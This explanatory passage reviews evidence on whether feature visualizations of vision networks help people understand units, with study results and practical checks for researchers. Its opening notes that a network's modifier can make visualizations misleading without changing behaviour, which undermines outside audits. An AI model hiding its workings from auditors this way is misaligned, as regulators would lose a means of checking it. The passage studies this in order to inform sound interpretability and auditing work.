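Geirhos and colleagues show that someone who can modify a network can make its visualizations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. They therefore advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on visualizations of networks that someone else trained.

They call the method useful for analysing hidden representations and recommend it for exploration but not for confirming a hypothesis. Olah and colleagues, who use the method, made a similar concession in 2017. They wrote that feature visualization would never give a completely satisfactory understanding by itself, and described it as one building block to combine with other tools. The remaining disagreement is about whether optimized images reveal the causes of a unit's activation better than photographs do.

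### Do the images help people predict a unit?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared optimized images with photographs. Participants saw examples of what activates an Inception-V1 channel and then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly, so guessing would be right half the time. The first experiment had 10 participants and the second had 23.

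| Examples shown | Correct with optimized images | Correct with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Nine most and nine least activating images (first experiment) | 82% | 92% |
| Nine most and nine least activating images (second experiment) | 72% | 91% |
| One most activating image (second experiment) | 65% | 73% |

A single optimized image therefore helped people, but not very much. The task was also easier than most real uses, because one of the two new photographs activated the channel extremely strongly and the other extremely weakly. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than others. Channels the researchers had picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than randomly chosen ones.

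Photographs may have an advantage here because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations of a network mainly concern its behaviour on natural inputs. This is reasonable, but a test on photographs doesn't show which kind of image better describes a unit's response to unnatural inputs.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) later tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two versions, each with a different patch covered. Participants chose which version activated the unit more. If an optimized image isolates what causes the activation, it should help people identify the patch that matters.

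People who saw nine optimized images were right 68% of the time, compared with 60% for those who saw no examples. Accuracy was 66% to 67% for people who saw photographs, a mix of photographs and optimized images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that the optimized images gave people a better causal understanding than these alternatives.

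Both studies used the visualization method of Olah and colleagues, and newer methods may do better. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which introduced MACO, recruited 191 people to repeat the covered-patch test with several methods. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with data from 174 people. Both the visualization method and the network significantly affected how often people chose correctly.

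*VITAL* (2025) introduced another method and tested it with 58 people. In the hardest task, participants described an optimized image in their own words without a hint about the unit. Their descriptions matched the intended concept better for VITAL's images than for competing methods' images. This shows that people can recognize what the images depict. Predicting when a unit will be active is a harder test, and a recognizable image can still leave out half of what activates the unit.

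Some of the older accuracy figures may also be too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, point out that people who see both the most and the least activating images can answer by elimination. To measure this, they replaced the most activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about the unit. People still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% of the time for the vision transformer ViT-B/32. Elimination can't explain the 65% in the table, because those participants saw no weakly activating images.

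Colin and colleagues then designed a test without such a shortcut. They extracted features from six vision transformers with sparse autoencoders, partly to avoid polysemantic units. For each feature, people saw an optimized image and nine photographs with heatmaps of where the feature was active. They clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The median score ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for a transformer trained on labelled photographs, where 50 is chance.

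People were most confident in their written descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though different people's descriptions agreed least for that model. Confidence in an interpretation is therefore weak evidence that it is correct. The study doesn't show how much the optimized images contributed, because everyone also saw photographs and heatmaps.

### Practical checks

A researcher who publishes a maximizing image should also report the unit's pre-activation on it, which shows whether the image activates a ReLU unit at all. Comparing that value with the highest one on a large set of photographs is also useful. Optimized images usually produce much higher activations, but Geirhos and colleagues found photographs that activated some units slightly more than the optimized images did in a network trained to resist adversarial examples. If such a photograph belongs to the set of allowed inputs,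 the optimized image does not maximize the unit.

Showing several restarts, each with its final activation, gives readers some idea of how much the image depends on the starting point. The number of steps also matters. Geirhos and colleagues chose it by eye for some of their pictures, using as few as 6 steps in some cases and 512 in others, and they note that there is no principled way to choose. Selecting the clearest image is fine for an illustration, as long as the caption discloses the selection.

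Researchers should also be open about their penalties and other regularizers, because hand-designed ones can introduce biases from outside the network, as Zhou and colleagues warn. A researcher can repeat the search with a different regularizer and report the activation separately from the penalty. If a detail disappears from the image but the activation hardly changes, that detail isn't necessary for the activation.

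Photographs that activate the unit help check conclusions drawn from a maximizing image. They should include moderately activating examples, because the most activating ones can miss patterns that reach, say, 70% of the maximum. For the unit |x| + 0.1x, examples near x = −1 would show that the unit also responds to negative x. However, a dataset can lack an important pattern that an optimized image may reveal. Bladon and Bent describe the opposite risk in their brain model, where the optimized images went beyond anything in natural images and may have exploited quirks of the model.

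The best test of a unit's description is whether it predicts how the unit's activation changes when someone edits an image. If a unit supposedly detects bananas, covering the banana should lower its activation, and changing the background should not. Adding a duck's head next to the banana would show whether the unit computes something like max(0, y₁) or max(0, y₁ − y₂), which a picture of its maximizing input can't show.
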